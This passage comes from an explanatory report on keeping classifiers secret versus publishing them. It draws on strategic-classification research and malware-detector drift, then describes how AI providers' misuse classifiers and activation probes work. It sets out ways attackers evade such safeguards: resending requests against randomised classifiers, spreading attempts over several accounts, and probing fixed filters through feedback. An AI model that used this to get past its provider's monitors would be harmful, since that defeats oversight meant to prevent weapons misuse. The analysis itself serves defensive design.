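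The first factor comes from agents who follow outdated advice. Suppose a college used to admit students who took course A but now, for good reasons, admits those who take course B. Good students can take either course, but not both. If the college announces the change, they switch at once. Otherwise they keep taking course A until people forget the old policy, and the college wrongly rejects them in the meantime.

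The second factor reflects the information the learner loses when the rule is secret. If the rule is public, people who have no chance of passing don't change their details, so the learner observes their true ones. If it is secret, they may change them anyway, and the learner can then detect that it wrongly rejected someone but not which of *k*ᵢₙ kinds of person it was.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Agents see every past classifier in full. The learner doesn't use randomness, and it finds out the correct verdict after each decision. Some classifier would also make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. The assumption that the learner always finds out the correct verdict fits security poorly, since an antivirus vendor may not hear about a miss for weeks, if ever. The multiplication also applies to the worst possible sequence of agents, so a typical sequence could lead to far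 fewer mistakes.

### Hiding one rule or drawing from several

A learner can also keep agents uncertain without hiding its classifiers. Geary and Gouk (2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, suggest choosing several classifiers and drawing one at random for each decision. The learner can publish all the classifiers and the odds of drawing each one, because agents still won't know which one they will face.

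Geary and Gouk illustrate this with three clusters of agents along a line. The unqualified agents, half the population, are in the middle, and the qualified agents are split evenly between the two ends. The learner has to use a single cut-off and pass everyone on one side of it. Geary and Gouk put the best cut-off between the middle cluster and one of the outer ones. Every unqualified agent can cross it, so the learner wrongly passes 0.5 of the population. The cut-off also fails many qualified agents at the far end, another 0.11 of the population, for a strategic risk of 0.61.

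Now let the learner toss a fair coin between two cut-offs, one that passes the left end and one that passes the right. No position passes both. An unqualified agent has to pick a side and gets through half the time:

0.5 × ½ = 0.25

A qualified agent also passes only half the time, which adds another 0.25 and brings the total risk to 0.5. This is lower than 0.61, but the learner could do as well by tossing a coin for each agent or by passing everybody.

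In a more encouraging example of theirs, the qualified agents form a disc and the unqualified ones form a ring around it. A random mixture of two classifiers lowers the risk from 0.43 to 0.34 because it deters some agents from gaming. For an agent who would otherwise fail, a guaranteed pass is worth 2 and an even chance of passing is worth 1. An agent who would have to give up 1.5 to game a classifier will therefore game a single known one but not the mixture.

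Geary and Gouk also tested mixtures of two decision trees, which are classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions. Compared with the best single tree, the mixtures raised accuracy by up to 0.15 on data about house prices, 0.13 on card fraud and 0.08 on consumer credit. These gains appeared only when gaming was moderately hard, because nobody does it when it is too hard and everyone can get past both trees when it is very easy. Mixing more than two trees helped little more. The two trees also need different weaknesses, because an agent who can easily satisfy both at once will get past whichever one is drawn.

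They then compared randomising with secrecy. The agents had a list of candidate trees but didn't know which one the learner was using. Each agent in turn received a verdict and reported it to the others, and 5% of the reports were wrong. On the card-fraud data, a hidden tree at first did at least as well as the published mixture, and on the other two datasets its early advantage was considerably larger. But within 100 reports on the card-fraud data, the agents had learned enough to reduce the hidden tree's accuracy to that of a published tree, which was lower than the published mixture's. Hiding the mixture also helped for a while, and afterwards it still performed about as well as a published mixture.

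The agents learn quickly because one report can carry a lot of information. When two candidate trees classify the same agent differently, a correct report multiplies the odds in favour of the right tree by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and three such reports multiply them by nearly 7,000.

People also share results in practice. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that asked the public to donate their data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score.

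The figure of 100 reports doesn't carry over directly to AI, because Geary and Gouk's agents had a list of candidates to choose from. People outside an AI company have no such list for its misuse classifier, so identifying it exactly would take far longer. But attackers only need to find an input that gets through, which Scan4You's customers did without knowing any scanner's rules.

### From loan applicants to attackers

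Much of the case for openness depends on there being people the learner wants to pass. A bank wants creditworthy applicants to succeed, so it benefits when they know how. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) illustrates this with a model in which an adversary chooses who applies next and the applicants want to pass. The learner picks its classifier at random. It does better if it shows applicants the chosen classifier before they respond than if it tells them only the probability of each classifier.

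Ahmadi and colleagues measure this by counting how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best fixed classifier would have made. If applicants see which classifier was drawn, and the adversary has chosen the order of applicants in advance, this excess grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3) for *T* applicants and a given set of classifiers. The bound on the excess per applicant is therefore ten times smaller for a million applicants than for a thousand. If applicants know only the odds, the excess per applicant may never shrink. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that when the draw is open, the learner and the applicants can "cooperate against the adversary".

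A provider cannot cooperate in this way with someone who wants help building a weapon. In misuse, the agent being classified is the adversary, so whatever helps that person pass is a loss to the provider. Ghalme and colleagues' formula can then favor secrecy, depending on whom it stops. Suppose hiding a filter's rule stops 100 people who would otherwise have reworded their requests and got through. If 90 are nurses and students with reasonable questions and 10 are attackers, secrecy causes 90 mistakes and prevents 10; if the proportions are reversed, it causes 10 and prevents 90. Strategic risk also counts every mistake equally, whereas a provider would presumably accept many needless refusals to stop one person from making a biological weapon. Secrecy can therefore be worthwhile for a misuse filter even when the price of opacity is positive.

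The result from Shao and colleagues changes in a similar way. In the college example, secrecy does harm because good students follow last year's rules. An AI provider, however, wants attackers to rely on last month's jailbreak and fail.

Planning is also easier when the two sides are completely opposed, because one side's errors can only help the other. By contrast, a bank that hides its rule has to worry about how applicants will misjudge it, since their errors can hurt the bank. A provider can design its classifier for an attacker who knows everything, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for testing, and treat any benefit from secrecy as a bonus.

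But a real filter also screens many harmless people, and some openness helps them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a model in which the learner gradually releases information about its rule, so that qualified agents learn enough to pass but unqualified ones don't learn enough to game the system. Anthropic's published list of topics for Fable 5's classifiers does a little of this. It can help a nurse understand why a question about blood tests got a weaker answer, but it reveals little about which wording would have changed the classifier's decision.

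Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, propose another kind of partial disclosure, in which the learner publishes a range of classifiers that includes the real one. The agents in their model are very cautious and change their details only if they would then pass every classifier in the range. A mortgage applicant may behave this way, but an attacker who loses nothing by failing can simply try. Geary and Gouk found that this approach also loses its advantage once agents can tell the candidate classifiers apart. When gaming takes little effort, watching other people's results isn't enough to do this, so agents have to probe deliberately, as attackers do.

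### Repeated attempts

Geary and Gouk's agents apply only once. A user of an AI system can send the same request again, and if the provider draws a new classifier each time, every attempt is another chance. If a request gets through with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Chance of getting through on one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
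|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |

In the three-cluster example, an unqualified agent gets through half the time, so it has a 75% chance of getting through at least once in two attempts, even if it learns nothing from the first. With a fixed classifier, repeating an identical request should produce the same verdict. But real services can be slightly random unintentionally, as the one Tuzhykov tested was.

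Repetition also weakens deterrence. The agent who wouldn't put in effort worth 1.5 for an even chance of passing had only one try. If preparing a request takes that much effort but resending it takes none, three tries give an 87.5% chance of passing, which is worth 1.75, so gaming is worthwhile again. Retries also mean that the provider isn't protected much when an attacker needs many answers. Someone who needs 20 answers, each with an even chance of getting through, has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all at the first attempt, but if they can keep retrying, they need 40 requests on average.

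One possible fix is to pick a classifier at random for each account and keep it. Resending a request from the same account then achieves nothing. However, the attacker can still probe that account's classifier like any other fixed one, or try the request from several accounts. If there are two equally likely classifiers and the attacker can beat only one of them, an attacker with five accounts has a 97% chance that at least one account uses the beatable classifier. This is close to Filiol's scheme, except that one person with five accounts can act as several colluding copycats. How well it works depends on how hard accounts are to get and whether a failed attempt leads to a penalty, such as a ban.

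A provider could instead run both classifiers on every request and block it if either one flags it, so an attack that beats only one would never get through. This would raise more false alarms. If each classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, drawing one at random gives about 1,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, while running both gives up to 2,000. In the three-cluster example, running both would reject everybody, because no position passes both cut-offs. Misuse classifiers agree far more often, since each lets through nearly all harmless requests. If the provider has enough computing power and can tolerate the extra refusals, running both looks safer than choosing between them at random. However, the combined filter is still a fixed rule, and attackers can probe it for inputs that pass both classifiers.

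## How fast malware detectors lose accuracy

To measure how quickly drift degrades a detector, researchers test it, without retraining it, on files from each month after its training data ends and plot the monthly scores. These detectors are usually trained classifiers, which resemble AI misuse classifiers more than signatures do.

### Why random splits hide the decay

Many researchers used to test malware classifiers in a way that made them look more accurate than they would be in real use. They shuffled all their files, split them into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had been the test set. Suppose a new malware family appears in June 2015 and researchers collect 100 variants of it. After shuffling, about 90 of them are in the training set, so the classifier only has to recognise about ten close relatives of files it was trained on.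 In real use, a classifier trained at the end of 2014 would have had no examples of that family.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference this makes, using two published detectors and 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin resembles Park's weighted words, except that training sets the weights and the "words" are features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid classifies apps by which of their functions call which others.

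The detectors were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of flags that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of malware that the detector catches, or one minus the miss rate.

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector scores 1.

| How the test was set up | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled files | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
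| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use, and it has the lowest scores. Mixing periods, as in the third row, is a subtle mistake because if all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can do well just by telling old apps from new ones, for example by checking whether they use recently introduced Android functions.

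A high share of malware in the test can also hide decay. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, the F1 scores in the realistic time order rose to 0.94 and 0.96. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, since its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1. On a test with 10% malware, the same detector would score 0.18. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

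Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same periods, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. For Android, they found estimates of that share ranging from 6% to 18.8% and chose 10%. Other researchers have since applied time-ordered testing to jailbreak detectors.

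### One number for a whole curve

To compare detectors whose curves cross, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a score called area under time, or AUT. It averages each month's score with the next month's, then averages the results:

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1)

where *f*₁ is the score in the first test month and *n* is the number of months. If the monthly scores are F1 scores, a detector that never makes a mistake has an AUT of 1. Here are two invented detectors over five months:

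| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Detector B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

For detector A, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, and their mean, the AUT, is 0.6375. Detector B has the same AUT, though A lost more than half its score and B only a seventh. AUT therefore measures how good a detector was over the whole period, not how steeply it declined. Someone who can retrain every month should prefer A, but B is probably better otherwise.

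Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network that used the same features as Drebin scored 0.64, although Drebin did better for the first few months. These results suggested that deep learning might lose accuracy more slowly.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) checked this in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps and two more years of testing. The neural network's advantage didn't last:

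| F1-based AUT after training on 2014 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The same two detectors scored 0.85 and 0.84 on shuffled files. Most of the loss came in the first two years or so, but the decline was uneven, which would make it hard to fit a half-life. Drebin's score, measured over three-month periods, fell from 0.75 at the start to 0.31 just after the second year, rose to 0.55 late in the fourth, then dropped to 0.14 in the final three months.

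Kan and colleagues also tried to make the detectors last longer by changing the share of malware in the training set. Raising it from about 10% to 95% cut the number of malicious apps that Drebin missed over four years from 13,251 to 5,878. But false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891, or about six more for each additional malicious app caught. Milder adjustments helped only a little, and the best mixture for Drebin raised its four-year AUT from 0.50 to 0.51.

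### Misses grow while false alarms stay low

F1 doesn't reveal which kind of error is growing. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, report the two separately for just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year for testing. The results for the best of the four, which combines many decision trees, were:

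| Test apps | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Months kept back from 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three classifiers followed the same pattern. They missed 52% to 56% of malware in the middle period and 64% to 70% in the last, while their false alarm rates stayed below 5%.

The starting miss rate of 1.7% is probably too low, because the test apps from the end of 2013 are older than the training apps from 2014. The 2016–2017 average may hide a large change, since the spread that Haque and colleagues report would fit a miss rate of roughly 20% in 2016 and 80% in 2017. The last row weights every year equally, although the collection contains 41,648 malicious apps from 2022, 794 from 2024 and only 23 from 2025. F1 scores recovered from 2019 to 2022 and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024, but the second fall is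 much less certain than the first because it is based on so few files.

The speed of decay also depends on the dataset. Haque and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on Android apps from 2012, in an older dataset. It missed 22% of malware in 2013 and 48% in 2014, but its miss rate then averaged about 45% from 2015 to 2018.

Changes in harmless apps seem to affect a classifier less than changes in malware do. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tracked this for Drebin in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, using Pendlebury and colleagues' dataset of apps. Drebin scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, and flags it as malware if the score is at least zero. The average score of harmless apps stayed well below zero throughout the test, while the average for malware started above zero, drifted down, and went negative after ten months.

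Because the score is a simple sum, Angioni and colleagues could work out how much each feature contributed to the drift:

change in the average malware score per month ≈ *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

Here *w* is a feature's weight and *m* is the monthly change in the share of malware that has the feature. For example, if a feature has a weight of 0.5 and the share of malware with it falls from 60% to 40% over ten months, *m* is −0.02 and the feature lowers the average score by 0.01 a month. A feature with a weight of −0.5, which Drebin treats as a sign of a harmless app, lowers the score by the same amount if it spreads from 10% of malware to 30% over the same period.

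Roughly 100 of Drebin's 465,608 features caused most of the decline. Many of the ones that spread through malware were commonly used web addresses. The scores don't show whether malware authors added these addresses to look harmless or just started using the same online services as everybody else. The detector declined more slowly when Angioni and colleagues limited the weight of the unstable features.

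This pattern is awkward for a vendor because users don't complain about the error that grows with age, which is missed malware. A vendor that tracked only its false alarm rate would have thought Haque and colleagues' classifier was improving.

### How reliable the labels are

All these tests require knowing which files are really malicious. Nobody can examine a million apps by hand, so researchers use VirusTotal to count how many antivirus products flag each file. Pendlebury et al., Kan et al. and Haque et al. all count an app as malicious if at least four products flag it and harmless if none do, and they leave out the rest.

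Antivirus verdicts on the same app change over time. In *Maat*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) describe an app that no product flagged in 2013. When they resubmitted it in 2018, 17 products flagged it, but six months later only 10 did. They recommend relabelling collections with fresh scans.

Haque and colleagues checked fresh scans and found the labels weakest in the year when their classifiers did worst. About 5% of the 2017 apps they had counted as malicious were no longer flagged by any antivirus product, compared with 0.05% of those from 2013. That is far too few to explain a miss rate near 80%. The classifiers also lost accuracy regardless of how many products had to agree before an app counted as malware, so label errors probably affect the exact figures more than the overall trend.

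Fresh scans can't correct another, more troubling error. If every antivirus product misses a malicious file, the researchers label it harmless, and a classifier that also misses it is scored as correct. Measured miss rates therefore leave out the malware that is hardest to detect.

### Malware that every product missed at first

Some of the malware in the TESSERACT and LAMDA tests may have come from attackers who were evading commercial antivirus products. With a newer collection, researchers can separately study files that, at least for a while, got past those products.

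*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. A classifier trained on files from the first 52 weeks caught 94.5% of the malware from the next 12 weeks, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

They conclude that their classifiers resist several weeks of drift. But twelve weeks is a short test, and a single figure for the whole period can't show whether the last week was worse than the first. About a third of the malicious files also belonged to just 12 families, so a classifier that detected those families well would already catch a large share of the malware. Windows malware may also drift more slowly than Android malware, as Kan and colleagues found when they extended their tests to Windows programs and PDFs.

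The same classifier did much worse on a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. None of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged these files at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged them when rescanning a month or more later.

When the classifier scored a malicious file and a harmless file picked at random, it gave the harmless file the higher score about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test. With files from the challenge set, it did so 4.6% of the time, about 15 times as often.

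Joyce and colleagues prefer a measure that averages precision across all possible thresholds, which fell from 0.997 in the ordinary test to 0.57 in the challenge test. Part of that fall occurred because precision drops when malware is rare, and only 2% of the files in the challenge test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. They also tested 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in that test, at under 1% of files, yet the classifier scored 0.90. Files from completely new families were therefore easier to detect than the malicious files in the challenge test, which had already evaded every product.

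The age of the files can't explain much of this difference. Joyce and colleagues took the challenge files from all 64 weeks, most of which fall inside the training period, so many were no newer than the files the classifier was trained on.

The difference doesn't prove deliberate testing either, because some malware writers may have checked their files in private first, as Scan4You's customers did, while others may have just written something unusual. The challenge set can't show how common such malware is, because Joyce and colleagues picked the files for being difficult.

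### Two kinds of upkeep

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent files. A defender can also harden a detector against deliberate evasion by training it on files altered to get past it. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that these are separate tasks and can interfere with each other. When they retrained hardened Android detectors on newer apps, the detectors recovered the accuracy they had lost to drift but became easier to evade. The protection from hardening also weakened as attackers gained more ways to alter their files. A training scheme that combined the two kept both benefits.

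A vendor that retrains its detector on schedule and sees accuracy recover may still have become more vulnerable to files altered to evade detection. Tests on ordinary files won't show this, so the vendor also has to keep testing on altered ones.

Methods for coping with drift don't always transfer to new data. Haque and colleagues tested one, CADE, on two collections of apps. On the older collection, it missed 12% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1%. On their own collection, it missed 47% with a false alarm rate of 17%.

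### Rules that anyone can read

Published signatures are a useful comparison because attackers can read them and don't have to probe for them. Many analysts share signatures in a language called YARA. A YARA rule lists patterns and which combinations of them should raise an alarm, so Park's fruit-and-basket rule would be easy to write in YARA.

*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories. Only about 94,400 of the rules were distinct. Half the repositories had not been updated for at least 782 days. The median lag was 4.2 years.

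The lag is the time between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in a repository that copies other people's rules, so it doesn't measure how long the rule keeps working. If an analyst publishes a rule in 2018 and a collector copies it in 2022, the lag is four years, even if the rule stopped working after a week. Similarly, 782 days without an update means only that nobody edited the repository, perhaps because its rules still worked, its owner lost interest or the malware disappeared.

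The differences between repositories also suggest that rules go stale because nobody maintains them. A feed maintained by the security company ReversingLabs had no lag, while a collection of over 2.4 million rules had an average lag of 3,021 days, or more than eight years. Both were public, so if publication itself made rules go stale, the ReversingLabs feed should have lagged too.

Attention also affects how soon a rule appears. The first public rule for WannaCry, a ransomware attack that made headlines worldwide, came out the day the malware became publicly known. For QakBot, which started as a banking trojan and later delivered other malware, the first specific rule that Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues found took 4,589 days to appear. Probing didn't cause this delay, because attackers can't evade a rule that doesn't exist yet.

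They also ran widely shared rules on real files and found that many caught little malware or raised a lot of false alarms. One rule, which looks for a common way of encoding data as text, raised 1,337 false alarms. But a rule for one malware family should miss all the others, so a low catch rate on a mixed collection doesn't show that anyone evaded the rule. To show evasion, researchers would have to follow one family and check whether its developers changed the part the rule matches soon after the rule came out.

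Neither the YARA study nor the drift measurements compare secret rules with published ones under the same conditions. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues left out private and commercial rules. Geary and Gouk compared hidden and published classifiers, but they simulated the agents trying to pass them.

A vendor could properly compare secret and published signatures by writing two equally good signatures for each of several hundred malware families, publishing one of each pair at random, and recording how long each kept matching new variants. The two signatures would have to go into separate products, because a malware author who kept changing a file until a shared product stopped raising an alarm would defeat both.

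## How AI providers' misuse classifiers work, and what is kept secret

Publishing a YARA rule reveals the whole detector. Anthropic, by contrast, has published how it builds its misuse classifiers, the compute needed to run them, and some error rates, but not the trained classifiers themselves. OpenAI and Google have described parts of their systems in less detail.

### One request, several checks

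Claude might refuse to tell a chemistry student why nerve agents are so poisonous, because Anthropic trains its models to turn down requests for help with chemical weapons. This training is weak protection on its own. In a test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with classifiers blocked 95.6%. The test may overstate how well the classifiers work, since Anthropic had also trained them on generated prompts in the style of known jailbreaks. Shuffled tests overstate the performance of malware detectors in much the same way.

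In the current design, a very small classifier called a probe also checks every exchange, using the numbers Claude computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe takes little compute. If it flags an exchange, a stronger classifier, which needs more compute, examines the request and the answer together. Otherwise the stronger classifier never runs. The probe might well flag a question about nerve agents, but the stronger classifier should let the student's question pass.

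These checks continue while Claude is writing. The classifier examines the answer a few tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and can stop it partway. If it waited for the complete answer, harmless users would have to wait too.

A slower review comes later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls this offline monitoring. Its classifiers can be more powerful than those that run during a conversation, because no user is waiting for them and they can cost more to run. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that people are already using and to estimate how often new ones appear. Since June 2026, it has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

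Late detection is still useful if the attacker needs a lot of help. Anthropic expects that a person without expert training who wanted to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A reviewer who notices the jailbreak after three days could prevent most of the harm. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little guidance.

Anthropic exempts some customers from its blocking classifiers after vetting them by hand. It checks whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. Anthropic has since expanded this arrangement by offering two versions of the same model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial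 work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may ask exactly the same question, and a classifier that uses only the text has to treat them alike. Vetting users lets a provider tell them apart. It also lets the provider help qualified users without teaching everyone else how to get past the filter, which was the difficulty with openness in the loan examples.

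### Written rules and invented conversations

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers because it starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content to allow. The rules permit a recipe for mustard, for instance, but forbid one for mustard gas. They also have to separate much closer cases, such as college chemistry homework and instructions for making a banned chemical.

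Anthropic says it next has Claude write many requests and answers for every category in the constitution. The company then varies these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. To reduce false alarms, it adds a fixed set of harmless questions written by a contractor.

Antivirus vendors usually have to wait for a malware sample, but a provider with a constitution can create examples of a harmful request before anyone has sent one. It can also cover a new kind of harm by adding a rule, generating more examples and retraining. But the examples depend on which harms the rule writers thought of and which jailbreak styles they already knew. A new style may be missing from the training data, just as a new malware family is missing from the previous year's samples.

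The first version had two classifiers, both language models. An input classifier checked the request, and an output classifier checked the answer as it appeared. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt this system for comparison, they built the input classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, fast model, and used an even smaller model for the output classifier.

An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. The improved 2025 version increased the computing power needed to run the model it protected by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's random sample of 5,000 conversations. That difference was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been anywhere from zero to considerably more than 0.38 points.

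Anthropic built its later cybersecurity classifiers somewhat differently. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it started with exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added new attacks generated by its own automated red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards). It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself, because Anthropic considers these the main route to widespread abuse. This method is closer to antivirus work, which also starts from examples of what it is meant to catch.

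### Reading both sides of a conversation

When separate classifiers check requests and answers, the one checking answers lacks the context of the request. For example, "About two hours, then let it cool" could come from a recipe for bread or for something dangerous, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this weakness.

In the version published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then each new part of the answer together with everything that came before. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. In red teaming, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as the older pair. But it needed about 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to read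 the answers too.

### Paying for the expensive check only when necessary

The next change was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are tolerable at the first stage because each flag leads only to a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager.

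If the first classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges go on to the second, then

average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would use. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from rebuilding the stronger classifier on a newer model and running it more efficiently, which alone cut compute threefold.

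The first classifier used about 77% of the remaining compute (0.33 out of 0.43), although it made none of the final decisions. The obvious way to save more was to replace it with something that used almost no compute.

### Probes on the model's activations

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations at each token. Normally the model uses them to work out the next token and then discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, much as Park's scanner did with "apple" and "basket":

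*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ + *b*

Here the *a*'s are activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe converts *z* into a probability that the exchange is harmful, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation.

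Because one odd token can produce a misleadingly high score, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training. Suppose four tokens in a row score −3, −3, 5 and −3. The third score alone corresponds to a 99% chance of harm, but the average, −1, corresponds to 27%.

A second difficulty is that each training example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and if training treated them as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrate the training on the tokens that most clearly show an exchange is harmful.

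In the final system, a probe screens all traffic. When it flags an exchange, the system combines the probe with a separate language-model classifier to make the decision. Tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks suggested that the two make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues report that this system uses one-eighth of the compute of the cascade without probes and less than one-fortieth of that of the exchange classifier. In the formula above, reducing *c*₁ to almost nothing would lower the average from 0.43 to 0.1, only about a fourfold reduction. So the final system presumably also sends fewer exchanges to the second stage, or uses less compute on each one there.

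| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers check | Request and answer separately | The whole exchange |
| What runs on every exchange | Two language-model classifiers | A probe |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on users | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% of traffic flagged |

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the 2025 design. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 27-fold. This is consistent with the fall from 23.7% to about 1%, although those percentages are for different models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

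The refusal figures are harder to compare. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures were measured differently. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on what it flagged. The 0.38% is the difference in refusal rates between a protected and an unprotected model in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The new system clearly flags very little, about 500 exchanges per million, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

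Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because it is easier to manipulate what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. Probes do hide more from attackers, who can see the text that a text classifier reads but can't see a closed model's activations. But attackers still find out whether a request succeeded, and that kind of feedback was enough for malware authors to evade signatures they had never seen. Probes also have to be replaced when the model changes, because the new model has different activations and the old weights no longer fit.

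### What other companies have published

OpenAI's system is similar in outline. OpenAI treats all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and it adapted the safeguards to each model. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, a fast classifier checks every conversation for cybersecurity or biology content, and a model trained to reason about safety then examines whatever the classifier flags. On two of the three models, other classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a problem, the system pauses the answer for a separate check on whether to continue.

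OpenAI has extended these protections one field at a time. It turned on its biological and chemical safeguards as a precaution when it released GPT-5, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the corresponding protections for cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

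Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers the same technique as Anthropic's probes. Three of the largest developers have now arrived at the idea of monitoring a model's activations. The general design is therefore largely public, but an attacker who reads their publications still doesn't learn which requests will get through.

A request may also pass through filters other than the model developer's. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that companies building products on someone else's model may want their own classifiers and user monitoring. A customer of such a product might not know which company blocked a request.

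Monitoring is one of five types of safeguard in current practice, according to *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to behave safely, restrict who has access and evaluate the model before release. Even a good jailbreak can't make a model reveal something it never learned, but filtering the data may also remove knowledge that legitimate researchers need.

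The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI developers "vary widely" in what they share about safeguards and monitoring. It also found little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

### What is public and what is withheld

Anthropic has published an unusually specific list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

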